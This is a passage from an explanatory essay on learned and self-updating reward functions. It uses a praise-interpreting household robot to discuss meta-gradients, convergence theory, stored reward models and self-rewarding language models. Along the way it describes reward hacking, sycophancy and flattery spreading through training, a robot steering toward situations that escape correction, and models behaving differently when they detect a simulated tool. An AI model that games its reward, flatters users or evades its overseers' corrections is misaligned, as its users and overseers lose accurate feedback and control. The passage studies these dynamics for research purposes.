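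3. *Differentiate back through the update.* Raising the new θ lowers the share of wearable shirts at a rate of 0.25, and raising s raises the new θ at a rate of 0.25. The slope of the outer objective with respect to s is therefore −0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625.
4. *Change the reward function.* With an outer learning rate of 4, s falls from 1 to 0.75. A new robot that starts from θ = 0 and makes one update will now fold 48% of its shirts inside out.

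Nobody had to tell the robot that the remark was sarcastic. But a harsher penalty always makes this robot improve faster, so the slope in step 3 is negative whatever the value of s, and s will pass its right value of −1 and keep falling. The outer objective measures folding, not how annoyed the owner was. An outer loop finds the reward that trains the robot best, which may be a poor interpretation of what people mean. A designer who wants an accurate interpreter has to include accuracy in the outer objective.

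In 2018, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh used this approach to learn an extra reward that they added to a game's own score. They adjusted the extra reward so that the player would score higher in the game after learning from both. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues extended the method to an agent's whole lifetime, and the learned rewards led new agents to explore.

An outer loop can also adjust a reward function without differentiating through the learner. *InterReal* (2026), a method for teaching robots to handle objects by imitating people, uses a second reinforcement learner to set the reward function for the first. The second learner earns reward when the robot's joints and the object move closer to where they should be. It trains only once every several rounds of ordinary training, so it adds little overhead. The method needs a correct movement for comparison, and praise has no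 obvious equivalent.

### A learning rule discovered by an outer loop

An outer loop can train more than the reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used one to learn an entire update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The rule was trained only in toy environments, but it also worked to some extent on Atari games.

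Its successor, DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*), trains a large population of agents that share one neural network, called the meta-network. The meta-network takes each agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for what the agent should do and predict next. At first the targets are random. The researchers then measure how well the agents perform and use a meta-gradient to improve the meta-network. After training, they keep the meta-network fixed and use it to train new agents from scratch.

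The researchers trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on 103 environments. Disco57 also worked in two other collections of environments that it had not trained on. On three further games that neither version had seen, more varied training improved performance. Across several benchmarks, the learned rules matched or beat the best human-designed rules. Some of the agents' predictions, which had no meaning assigned in advance, came to anticipate events such as large rewards.

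Every game in DiscoRL supplied its reward as a number, so DiscoRL does not show that an outer loop can learn to interpret praise. In the robot, DiscoRL would replace the rule that moves V towards r, but not the source of r. The same method could train an interpreter of praise if the outer objective were something like the share of wearable shirts.

Such training takes a lot of computation. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, and that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best result. To use less computation, he trained a DiscoRL-style rule for 225 million steps on 16 games made from random neural networks. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. On the moon-landing game LunarLander, it averaged 47 points, against −185 for the untrained rule and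 188 for DQN, a standard algorithm written by hand.

Results varied a lot between five agents that used the same learning rule and differed only in their random starting points. On Space Invaders, three scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule. A robot maker could face the same problem, with one interpreter producing good robots in most homes and useless ones in others.

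### A slow check on a fast learner

The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a general argument for outer loops in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Slow processes such as natural selection and bankruptcy select by real outcomes but supply very little information. A company makes millions of decisions, and whether it ends up bankrupt tells the owner almost nothing about which ones were wrong. Fast processes such as learning and planning can use much more detailed feedback but may optimize for the wrong goal. Combining the two lets the fast processes do most of the learning while the slow one removes any fast process that has gone badly wrong.

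Gwern's clearest example is a 2018 DeepMind system that played capture the flag. Each of its 30 agents learned quickly from its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. An agent could collect many of these rewards and still lose, for instance by ignoring its teammates. After each set of matches, the outer loop replaced losing agents with copies of better ones, altering the copied internal rewards as well. Wins were too rare to teach agents individual moves, but the outer loop could use them to select which internal rewards agents should learn from.

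A reward interpreter corresponds to those internal rewards. It can give the household robot feedback hundreds of times a day, and the maker can later check which robots folded well. If an interpreter treats sarcasm as praise, the maker can replace it without knowing exactly what went wrong.

Gwern extends the argument to pain, which he sees as a check on plans that would injure the body. He describes attempts to make gloves and socks that warned people who could not feel pain. The patients ignored the warnings, and when the designers added electric shocks, some turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it back on. A check therefore works only if the learner can't disconnect it.

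The argument depends on three conditions that Gwern discusses. Selection improves things only if successful ones can be copied, copies vary, and their differences affect which survive. Companies vary and fail, but a successful company can't make an exact copy of itself, so companies improve slowly. Cultures rarely die out, and when they do, the cause may have little to do with most of their beliefs. Software is easy to copy, so robots meet the first condition. They may not meet the last, because customers could choose a robot for its price and hardly notice its interpreter.

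Fast learning can also work against selection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that could decide when to mate. The agents learned from a reward based on energy, and since mating provided none, they became less likely to choose it. Evolution, the outer loop, was too slow to correct this, so the researchers repaired the inner reward themselves by adding a fixed reward for mating. With that reward, learning kept populations alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction.

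Even a working backstop acts only after some learners have failed. Those failures do little harm in a simulation but may be unacceptable in somebody's home. If a maker gives every robot the same interpreter, there will also be no better version to copy when it fails.

### When the outer measure is wrong

Every outer loop scores learners by some measure, and errors in that measure pass into the reward functions it produces. A robot maker might use subscription renewals. Suppose one interpreter produces robots that fold 90% of shirts correctly, and 70% of their owners renew. Another produces robots that fold only 80% correctly but chat pleasantly, and 75% of their owners renew. The outer loop will select the second interpreter, and further rounds of selection will make the problem worse.

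*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) tries to avoid permanent goals set by a designer because they may not suit new conditions. In its simulations, agents that behave well survive, with no explicit fitness function. But the designer still creates the world and decides what it takes to survive there. People decide which household robots to keep, so the robots' survival would measure much the same thing as renewals.

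The measure can mislead even when the goal is right, because the people around a learner also learn. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. To find out who had improved, the researchers paired the trained agent with its partner as it had been before training. This pair scored 0.12 less than the original team, so the agent itself had become slightly worse, and the gain came from the partner or from their adjustment to each other.

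An owner may similarly learn to lay shirts out so that a clumsy robot can fold them. The share of wearable shirts would then rise, and the outer loop would reinforce the robot's interpreter for an improvement the owner made. Luo and Li's remedy is to test learners with new partners. The robot's folding would be measured in a home where nobody has adapted to it.

### How many lifetimes, and how long?

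Singh and colleagues searched only reward functions made of four numbers, yet running all 3,240 candidates for one lifetime each takes 243 million steps in total. A robot maker that tested each candidate for a year in one home would need 3,240 home-years. One lifetime per candidate would also be too few, because luck affects how any single lifetime turns out.

Luck can matter a lot in comparisons like Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's. Learning with evolution lasted 61 steps longer on average than learning alone, but individual trials varied by about 500 steps either way. If the trials were independent, the difference would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 480 trials of each kind. A maker comparing two interpreters with a similarly small difference would need nearly a thousand homes. Meta-gradients reduce the number of trials by using information from within each lifetime, but they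 still depend on a reliable measurement of the result.

*Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) distinguishes myopic meta-gradients, which measure the outcome after one update, from those that measure it after several. Looking further ahead takes more memory and computation. According to *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026), a straightforward calculation has to store the steps of every inner update and compute computationally demanding second derivatives. Engineers therefore often cut the calculation short.

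If the outer loop measures results over too short a window, it can change the reward in the wrong direction. Suppose the robot asks its owner how to fold a new kind of shirt. The question might take two minutes today and save half a minute on each later day. After one day, the robot has lost two minutes by asking, so an outer loop that measures then will lower the reward for asking. After a week, the robot has saved one minute overall (6 × 0.5 − 2), so an outer loop that measures then will raise it. In the simulation with boxes, no agent can eat before step 10,000, so an outer loop that stops measuring at step 5,000 will give every reward function the same score.

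Gaspard's results include a milder version of this problem. On Acrobot, where an agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a target, agents trained with his rule were still failing almost every time at 500,000 steps, but four of the five had learned to reach the target by four million. An outer loop that evaluated them at 500,000 steps would have rejected a rule that was slow but mostly worked.

### Old rewards in new conditions

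An outer loop adapts a reward function to the environments it was run on. The best reward in the food-and-water world depends on thirst preventing the agent from eating. If that agent is moved to a world where thirst does no harm, being hungry and thirsty will still earn it less reward than being hungry alone, so it may keep walking to the water. Its value function can adjust to the new world, but its reward function stays the same for life. The useful errors that Batali and Grundy found carry a similar risk, because they depend on regularities that another world may lack.

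DiscoRL's results suggest that more varied training makes this less likely, but nobody can list every new condition in advance. Gaspard's training games lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, which may be why his rule was slow on Acrobot, where the agent has to build up momentum before it can reach the goal. He can't tell whether the games were too similar or the training was too short.

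A learned rule can outperform a hand-designed one in new conditions. Luo and Li also tested Disco103 in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, and compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for training teams. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, often because the two cooks got in each other's way. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, even though the rule came from environments with a single learner.

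A designer can expect some conditions to change and let the parts of the praise interpreter that depend on them be learned after delivery. The outer loop could test interpreters in homes with different jokes, accents and habits, and select those that best learn a new family's way of speaking. This would fix how the interpreter learns, but the score for "nice work" would be learned in each home. That learning would still need outside correction, because the outer loop cannot act again until the maker has measured how these robots turned out.

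## Checking whether the loop settles

How much outside correction a robot needs in its new home depends on how quickly its interpreter goes wrong between corrections. A toy calculation shows the relationship, using invented numbers and one adjustable value, though a real interpreter has far more.

Let w be the interpreter's score for "nice work", and let v be what the phrase is really worth. Each time the robot hears the phrase, there is a probability p that outside correction supplies v as the target, perhaps because the owner's face is in view. Byrnes's overrides are one form such corrections could take. The rest of the time, the interpreter supplies its own target, w + b, where b is an inflation, such as a tendency to hear remarks as slightly kinder than the speaker meant them. If each update moves w a fraction a of the way to its target, the expected change is

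a[p(v − w) + (1 − p)b]

A value of w that makes this zero is a *fixed point*, where updates cancel out on average. With v = 1, the outcomes are:

| Chance of correction, p | Inflation | Where w ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nowhere in particular |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.95 |
| 0.1 | 5% of w | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 5% of w | 20 |
| 0.1 | 12% of w | grows without limit |

### No correction

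With neither correction nor inflation, every value of w is a fixed point, so random errors make it drift. If a is 0.1 and each target is typically off by 0.5, up or down, w will typically be 0.5 from its starting point after 100 encounters and 5 from it after 10,000. If one encounter in ten brings a correction, the spread in w from the same noise never exceeds about 0.36.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tested something close to the uncorrected case on a small language model. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow, and was trained on that reward. Zhong repeated the run 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and all 60 models ended up somewhat different. One claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China. Others declared love for the universe or wrote strings of hyphenated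 nonsense.

The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A model that gave every answer a 9 would therefore learn nothing, so uniformly inflated scores can't explain why the runs separated. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices, but the results are consistent with a system that doesn't settle into any particular state.

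### Inflation

With a constant inflation, setting the expected change to zero gives

w = v + (1 − p)b/p

At b = 0.05, the lasting error is 0.45 if one encounter in ten brings a correction, and 4.95 if only one in a hundred does. Both loops are stable, but after a disturbance each returns to a value that is off by that amount.

The consequences are worse for sarcasm, which should score −1. The first loop settles at −0.55, which is too mild but still negative. The second settles at +3.95, so the robot treats sarcasm as high praise. Even if all scores inflated equally and remarks kept their order, praise would become too important relative to other rewards. A robot with a fixed penalty of −2 for a flat battery might let the battery run down to hear a remark it scores at 5.95.

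Inflation may also grow with the estimate, as when a robot that values a phrase highly reads more into every faint version of it. Let b = gw. The expected change is now

a[pv − (p − (1 − p)g)w]

and the loop settles only when p is greater than (1 − p)g. This is the condition missing from Byrnes's account of the flatterer, whose every compliment makes the next one more rewarding. At p = 0.1 and g = 0.05, corrections outweigh inflation and w settles at about 1.82. At g = 0.12 they don't, because 0.9 × 0.12 is 0.108, and w grows without limit.

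The growth can be slow enough to miss. With a = 0.1 and a correct starting score of 1, the diverging interpreter reaches about 1.2 after 20 encounters and 2.1 after 100, but 17.5 after 1,000. In a short trial, it would look like an interpreter that scores slightly too high. A loop that only just settles may also be useless in practice. At p = 0.05 and g = 0.05, it settles at twenty times the right score.

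All these cases assume that outside corrections are right. If a polite owner smiles at badly folded shirts, more frequent correction will make the interpreter settle faster on the value of a polite smile.

### Two guarantees from mathematics

Mathematicians have general conditions under which a repeated update must settle. The simplest concerns *contraction mappings*. Let F be the rule that turns the current interpreter w into the next one, ignoring noise. F is a contraction if some number k below 1 satisfies

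|F(w) − F(u)| ≤ k|w − u|

for every pair of interpreters w and u. In other words, one update always brings any two interpreters closer together by at least a fixed proportion. If F also keeps every interpreter within the set under consideration, and that set has no gaps a sequence could converge into, then F has exactly one fixed point. From any start, n updates reduce the distance to it to at most kⁿ times what it was.

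In the toy loop, k is 1 − a(p − (1 − p)g). With a = 0.1 and p = 0.1, k is 0.9945 for 5% inflation and 1.0008 for 12%. Without correction or inflation, k is exactly 1, so two interpreters that start apart stay apart. The theorem guarantees one destination but not that it is the right one, and the loop that settles at 20 is also a contraction.

A learner with a changing interpreter really has two updates running at once. The policy and value function learn from the reward, and the interpreter learns from corrections. The theory of *two-timescale stochastic approximation* covers this arrangement when one part learns much faster. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, states the standard result. In the robot's case, let x be everything the policy and value function have learned, and y the interpreter:

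x(n+1) = x(n) + α(n)[H(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

y(n+1) = y(n) + β(n)[G(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

H and G are the average directions of learning, and α(n) and β(n) are the step sizes at update n. The theorem needs five conditions:

- A small change in x or y changes H and G by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than the squares of x and y.
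- The step sizes shrink, but not too fast. Each sequence must add up to infinity, so that learning can reach any distance, while the squares must have a finite sum, so that noise dies away. The ratio β(n)/α(n) must go to zero.
- x and y stay bounded.
- For any interpreter held still, x has a single stable resting point, λ(y), which moves gradually as y changes. Once x is there, y has a single resting point, y*, that it reaches from any start.

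Then, with probability 1, the interpreter converges to y* and the rest of the learner to λ(y*). For example, if α(n) = 1/n^0.6 and β(n) = 1/n, the interpreter's steps are about a sixteenth the size of the policy's by the thousandth update. The interpreter therefore stays almost fixed while the policy adapts to it, and it learns from a policy that has nearly finished adapting.

A designer can choose the step sizes, but the other conditions depend on the robot and the household. Borkar notes that boundedness usually needs its own proof. In the toy loop with 12% inflation, for example, the average direction of learning is smooth, yet w never stops growing.

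### The robot chooses its own data

So far p has been a constant, but the robot's behaviour affects how often anyone corrects it. Suppose that once w exceeds 2, the robot spends most of its time near a visitor who says "nice work" to everything, and the owner's corrections fall from one encounter in ten to one in a hundred. With the constant inflation of 0.05, the loop has two stable fixed points, and w moves toward 1.45 when it is below 2 and toward 5.95 when it is above 2.

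Which one the robot reaches may depend on luck, because ordinary noise can push w past 2, after which the robot gets fewer of the corrections that would pull it back. The robot doesn't need to foresee this effect for it to happen, but a learner that does foresee it can cause it deliberately, which is the problem of rigging.

Borkar extends the theory to data that depend on the learner, provided that the probabilities change gradually as it learns and every kind of event remains reachable from every other. A robot that permanently stops folding shirts when its owner is in the room breaks the second requirement, because the owner's reactions to its folding no longer appear in the data. The two fixed points can exist even when the probabilities change gradually. If corrections became gradually rarer around w = 2, the robot could end up near 1.45 or near 5.95.

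Convergence from any start requires a single destination, as *Finite-Time Convergence Rates of Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation under Markovian Noise* (2021) also notes for the fast part of the system. Without one, Borkar can prove only that the slow part approaches a set of states within which the average dynamics could keep moving forever, given arbitrarily small jolts. Such a set might be a point or a cycle. When the fast part has several possible long-run patterns, the theory generally doesn't determine which of them the slow part will respond to, and Borkar describes finding a rule for this as a remaining challenge.

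A designer may need to judge two identical robots differently, because the loop can have more than one resting point. Testing one robot from one starting point cannot show how many there are.

### The teacher changes

The theorem's shrinking steps suit a target that stays put. In a household, v moves. Suppose the family slowly gives "nice work" a warmer meaning, so that v rises by 0.001 per encounter. Leaving inflation aside, an interpreter with a constant step size follows at a distance of

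0.001/(ap)

With a fixed step size of a = 0.1, the interpreter lags behind v by 0.1 if one encounter in ten brings a correction (p = 0.1), and by 1 if one in a hundred does. An interpreter whose step size shrinks as 1/n does much worse. After 1,000 encounters, v has risen by a full point, but at p = 0.1 this interpreter has moved only about a tenth as far.

With a constant step size, the theorem no longer guarantees that w will converge, because every noisy target keeps moving it. Larger steps let w adapt to the family sooner, but they also make it respond more to pranks and misheard remarks. A designer who wants tracking therefore has to accept some permanent jitter and weigh it against lag. More frequent correction reduces both jitter and lag, so it is more valuable than any choice of step size.

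### When shared parameters make errors grow

A real interpreter is a network that uses the same parameters for many remarks, and this sharing can cause growth even without built-in inflation. The classic demonstration is a counterexample that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1996. It concerns value functions but carries over to an interpreter that trains on its own predictions.

Suppose the interpreter has one adjustable number, w, and scores a nod at w and a cheer at 2w. With no outside correction, each training round moves both scores towards 0.9 times the interpreter's current score for the next reaction. A nod always leads to a cheer, and a cheer to another cheer. Nothing of real worth ever follows either, so the right score for both is 0.

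This would work if the nod and the cheer had separate entries in a table. The cheer's score would fall by 10% each round, the nod's score would follow it, and both would approach 0. The update is a contraction with k = 0.9.

With the shared number, start at w = 1. The nod scores 1 and the cheer scores 2, and the target for both is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The nod's score should rise while the cheer's should fall, but w can't do both. The best compromise, which minimises

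(w − 1.8)² + (2w − 1.8)²

is w = 1.08. The next round starts from there and adds another 8%. After 100 rounds w is about 2,200, although the interpreter has fitted its targets as well as it could every time.

The result depends on the mix of data. Nods and cheers count equally in this fit, and w grows whenever nods make up more than a third of the examples. A learner training on events as they happened would see one nod followed by a long run of cheers, and w would shrink. Outside correction would also stop the growth if more than about 7.4% of the targets were the true value of 0, because that would offset the 8% expansion.

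This combination can diverge, but it doesn't always. DQN, the game-playing algorithm that served as Gaspard's benchmark, trains a shared network partly on its own predictions and usually learns, helped by real rewards and by targets that it holds fixed for long stretches. Some algorithms have also been proved to converge. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for TDC(λ), even though TDC(λ) learns from behaviour other than its own. The proof first has to establish boundedness, partly by showing that the fast quantities stay within a limit set by the largest slow value so far. But value-learning algorithms receive a reward signal from outside themselves, and an interpreter that has lost its corrections has no equivalent outside signal.

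### Habits that spread alongside reward

An interpreter can settle while the policy it trains is still changing. If the policy picks up habits such as flattery or hiding mistakes, the feedback the interpreter receives changes too. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures behind each change, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team checked the framework on several training set-ups and models.

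The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is plausible because the updates are divided among the tasks. If 10,000 updates are split evenly over 10 tasks, a habit that helps in only one task has 1,000 chances to be strengthened. With 100 tasks, it has 100. A habit that helps in every task has 10,000 chances in both cases, if what the model learns in one task carries over to the rest.

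An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or doesn't. Reward-seeking prevails as tasks become more diverse, if it improves performance on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Its author warns that several assumptions are unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. One reader objected that drives specific to a situation may make the best strategies easier to find.

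Varied training helped DiscoRL's learning rules work in new games. But if the prediction holds, when robots learn from praise, variety may also favour a robot that works out what its interpreter scores highly over one that simply learns to fold. The first kind of robot will find the interpreter's mistakes.

#### The arithmetic of a spreading trait

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a trait can spread when nobody rewards it. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. For a trait visible in the answer itself, the change in its average level is

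change in trait = covariance of ω and s

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose 20% of a robot's remarks flatter its owner, and one training step makes each flattering remark 1.2 times as likely and every other remark 0.95 times as likely. The covariance between flattery and these multipliers is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises to 24% of remarks. The increase is the same even if training rewarded only well-folded shirts, and flattering remarks tended to accompany them.

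The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. Across runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then gave each trained model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

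Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. An accurate reward signal had made them sycophantic. Agreeing with the user was never the goal, but it was probably more reliable than the small model's own arithmetic. The covariances, summed over training, closely matched the change in behavior.

The equation is a way of accounting for a change and does not forecast one, because calculating ω takes the model from after the update as well as the one before it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a forecast from the model as it stands before reinforcement learning. It uses the fraction π of attempts that show a behaviour and the gap g in average advantage between attempts with the behaviour and those without it. The log-odds of the behaviour then grow at a rate proportional to

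gπ(1 − π)

The model's developers fitted the remaining constant to one run and reused it for other runs. They found that behaviours present at the start were informative, but their frequency could change greatly during training.

Under the formula, rare behaviours also grow slowly, so seeing little change early on is poor evidence that the loop is stable. For the same gap, a behaviour present in half of all attempts gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one present in 1%. A robot's flattery could stay rare for months and then spread quickly, even if neither the interpreter nor the owner changed.

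### What an assessor can measure

The quantities in the toy calculation all have counterparts in a real system's training logs. An assessor can start with p by recording, for each update, whether the target came from outside or from the interpreter itself. The overall p may hide important kinds of input that get no outside correction. If 100 of 1,000 updates used outside correction but all 100 followed spoken remarks, p is 0.1 overall but 0 for text messages, so the scores for text messages can drift.

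For the remaining updates, subtracting the current score from the interpreter's own target estimates inflation. The average of these estimates is b, and plotting them against the score shows whether inflation grows in proportion to the score, and at what rate, g. The assessor can then check whether p exceeds (1 − p)g, and by how much. This takes a fair amount of data. If single targets have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.05, too large to tell an inflation of 0.05 from none. With 900 targets, the standard error falls to about 0.017.

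The assessor can also test the loop without estimating inflation. The assessor makes two copies of the interpreter, changes one so that their scores for a phrase differ by 1, and gives both the same remarks and corrections. In the toy loop with 10% correction and 5% inflation, the average gap shrinks to 0.58 after 100 encounters, but with 12% inflation it widens to 1.08. The assessor should then repeat the test with each copy training its own robot, because fixed recordings would never show the two resting points at 1.45 and 5.95.

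Copies may converge on the wrong score, so the assessor also needs fresh judgements from the owner. These should cover a random sample of recent remarks, including ones that led to no correction at the time. If single judgements vary by about 1, the assessor will detect an error of 0.45 from 25 of them, but probably not one of 0.1. To measure tracking, the family can agree on a new gesture of approval and count the encounters before the interpreter scores it correctly.

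The policy also needs monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misbehaviour at successive steps of reinforcement learning, which helps the company decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI also has different models continue the same set of real conversations, because changes in users and tasks would otherwise make the models hard to compare. But automated monitors can miss misbehaviour, and a model may act differently if it recognises that a tool is simulated. An assessor who is tracking a specific trait, such as flattery, and has access to successive versions of the model can also use Soubki and colleagues' covariance, which shows whether a training step is spreading the trait.

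Detecting a rare habit takes a large sample. If a robot flatters in 1% of its remarks, an assessor who reads 100 remarks has a 37% chance of finding no flattery. Reading 300 reduces that chance to about 5%.

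## Learning after outside feedback stops: stored praise and self-grading

An owner who is happy with a robot's folding will probably stop commenting on it, and nobody comments while the family is away. The robot can then go without reward for folding, use a stored interpreter that no longer changes, or keep updating its interpreter from its own judgements. Researchers have tested stored interpreters mainly in simulated learners, and self-updating ones mainly in language models.

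### Storing a caregiver's rewards

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulated a learner whose caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes. The learner moves around a small grid with three obstacles and a green square. It receives a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward, and the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square.

An ordinary reinforcement learner then stops going to the square. If the square is four steps away, the trip used to bring a penalty of 0.18 and a reward of 0.4, a net gain of 0.22. Without the caregiver, the trip brings only the penalty, while standing still brings none. By adapting correctly to its new rewards, the learner unlearns what the caregiver taught.

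Another version of the learner stores the caregiver's rewards and trains a network to predict them from the situation and the action. Its total reward is

reward = E + P × S + (1 − P) × I

where E is the cost of moving, S is the caregiver's reward and I is the network's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the network, a reward model, takes over when the caregiver leaves. Most moves earn nothing from the caregiver, so a network could be right nearly all the time by always predicting zero. The researchers prevented this by balancing rewarded and unrewarded moves in the training data. With its stored reward model, the learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

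The stored model also helped in new conditions. Some learners practised with one obstacle and then moved to grids with five, where the caregiver was absent. They did better than learners that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as well as learners that still received the caregiver's real rewards. The reward model's task was easier than the policy's, because it only had to recognise arrival at the green square, while the policy had to find a way around new obstacles.

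In another task, the caregiver gave a reward when a second player reached the square, who could get there only if the learner moved a boulder out of the way. Learners with a stored reward model kept helping after the caregiver left, and those without one stopped. A real caregiver might praise the learner for moving the boulder. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the learner could then treat moving boulders as the goal and keep moving them when nobody needed to get past.

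The method failed when the researchers trained the reward model on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the learner collected more and more internal reward but reached the square less often. The undertrained model scored some moves inconsistently, and the learner exploited this by walking in loops, much as the virtual dogs could have exploited real praise.

The simulated caregiver supplies a ready-made numerical reward and never makes a mistake, so a household robot would face a harder problem. The simulation still shows that a stored reward model is enough to keep socially taught behaviour going after outside feedback stops. This may be one reason people do not need constant praise, though habit or imagined approval might have the same effect.

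#### When to stop relying on the caregiver

Giving feedback takes the caregiver's time and delays the learner's independence. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a learner is ready for independence when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

Here B is the benefit of a reward model trained on n pieces of feedback, and C is the cost of giving that feedback. The learner should stop collecting feedback when one more piece would add more to C than to B.

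For example, suppose a robot's misunderstandings force its owner to refold 80 shirts a year, and each hour of feedback halves that number. The first hour saves 40 shirts a year, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5. If an hour of feedback is as much trouble as refolding 8 shirts, the owner should stop after the third.

A learner can't calculate B accurately because it doesn't know what situations it will face. The researchers suggest that cultural evolution, acting as an outer loop, could at least estimate the average benefit. Their rule also assumes that the stored model's value is fixed once training ends. If the family starts using "nice work" as a joke, misunderstandings will increase and another hour of feedback may be worthwhile again. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding when a household should pause feedback than when it should end feedback for good.

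### Rewards in only part of the house

Feedback can also be missing in only some places. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, studied a simulated plant-watering robot that does not always see its reward. It earns +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. These rewards count towards its true score even when it can't see them.

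In the first test, the robot could see its reward at any step by taking a penalty of 0.2. The researchers compared three ways of handling the rewards it did not see.

- A robot that counted unseen rewards as zero kept paying to see them. Watering a dry plant appeared to be worth 0.8 when it paid and nothing when it didn't.
- A robot that learned only from the rewards it saw paid whenever it watered a plant.
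- A robot that trained a reward model on the rewards it saw, and used the model's predictions for learning, soon stopped paying and came close to the best possible score.

In the second test, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of a room. The robot with a reward model watered plants properly in both halves, and its model was about as accurate on the right as on the left. This worked because the two halves were alike. No method can guarantee this result, because the robot would have received the same feedback in a room where the plants on the right should stay dry.

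The researchers then added cacti, which the robot should not water, but only in the half where it saw no rewards. The cacti looked different from the other plants, yet the robot watered them about as often. Its reward model was almost perfect in the left half, where rewards were visible, so a designer who tested it only there would have found nothing wrong. Its average error in the other half was about two billion times as large.

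#### Using disagreement as a warning

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points on the same visible rewards. The models tend to predict similar rewards for familiar plants and different rewards for strange ones. At each training step, the method samples N of these models and improves the policy using the k that give it the lowest scores.

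The same method could help with an unfamiliar remark. Suppose a robot tries a new fold, its owner says "well, that's certainly a shirt", and ten reward models score the result. Seven give it +0.8 and three give it −0.6. An ordinary learner would use the average, +0.38, and repeat the fold. A cautious learner would use either the average of the five lowest scores, −0.04, or the lowest score, −0.6, and would not repeat the fold in either case.

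In the researchers' last test, the half without visible rewards contained several kinds of plant that the robot had never seen. With an ordinary reward model, the robot watered one of these kinds about four times per episode, more often than it watered the familiar plants in the other half. A policy that used the five worst of ten models watered this kind a fifth as often, while watering familiar plants slightly more than before. Using only the worst model made little further difference for this kind.

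Caution may leave some of the strange plants without water they need. It also works only when the models disagree. If every recording of "nice work" in the training data was sincere, all 500 models may confidently score a sarcastic one as praise.

### Language models that grade their own answers

The reward models in these studies stay the same unless new rewards arrive from outside. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, instead tried a judge that changes along with the model it trains. They reasoned that a frozen reward model limits how good the language model can become. In their method, one model does both jobs:

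1. The researchers train Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with good answers written by people. They also give it 1,630 examples of judging, in which the scores agree with human rankings.
2. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions, and the model in training writes four answers to each.
3. The same model scores each answer out of five, adding a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
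4. The best and worst answers form a pair. A method known as direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, without training a separate reward model.
5. The updated model writes and judges the next set of answers.

GPT-4 judged the model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before it trained on its own scores, 15.4% after one round of that training and 20.4% after two. Its own judging also improved, with its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rising from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although neither round included further examples of judging.

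A model's ability to judge its own answers therefore doesn't have to get worse when it trains on those judgments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of following instructions, so getting better at one helps with the other. But they ran only a few rounds of training, and the average answer more than doubled in length. Judges tend to prefer long answers, which may explain some of the gain. The model also made little progress in mathematics, a weakness that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address by judging each step of a solution.

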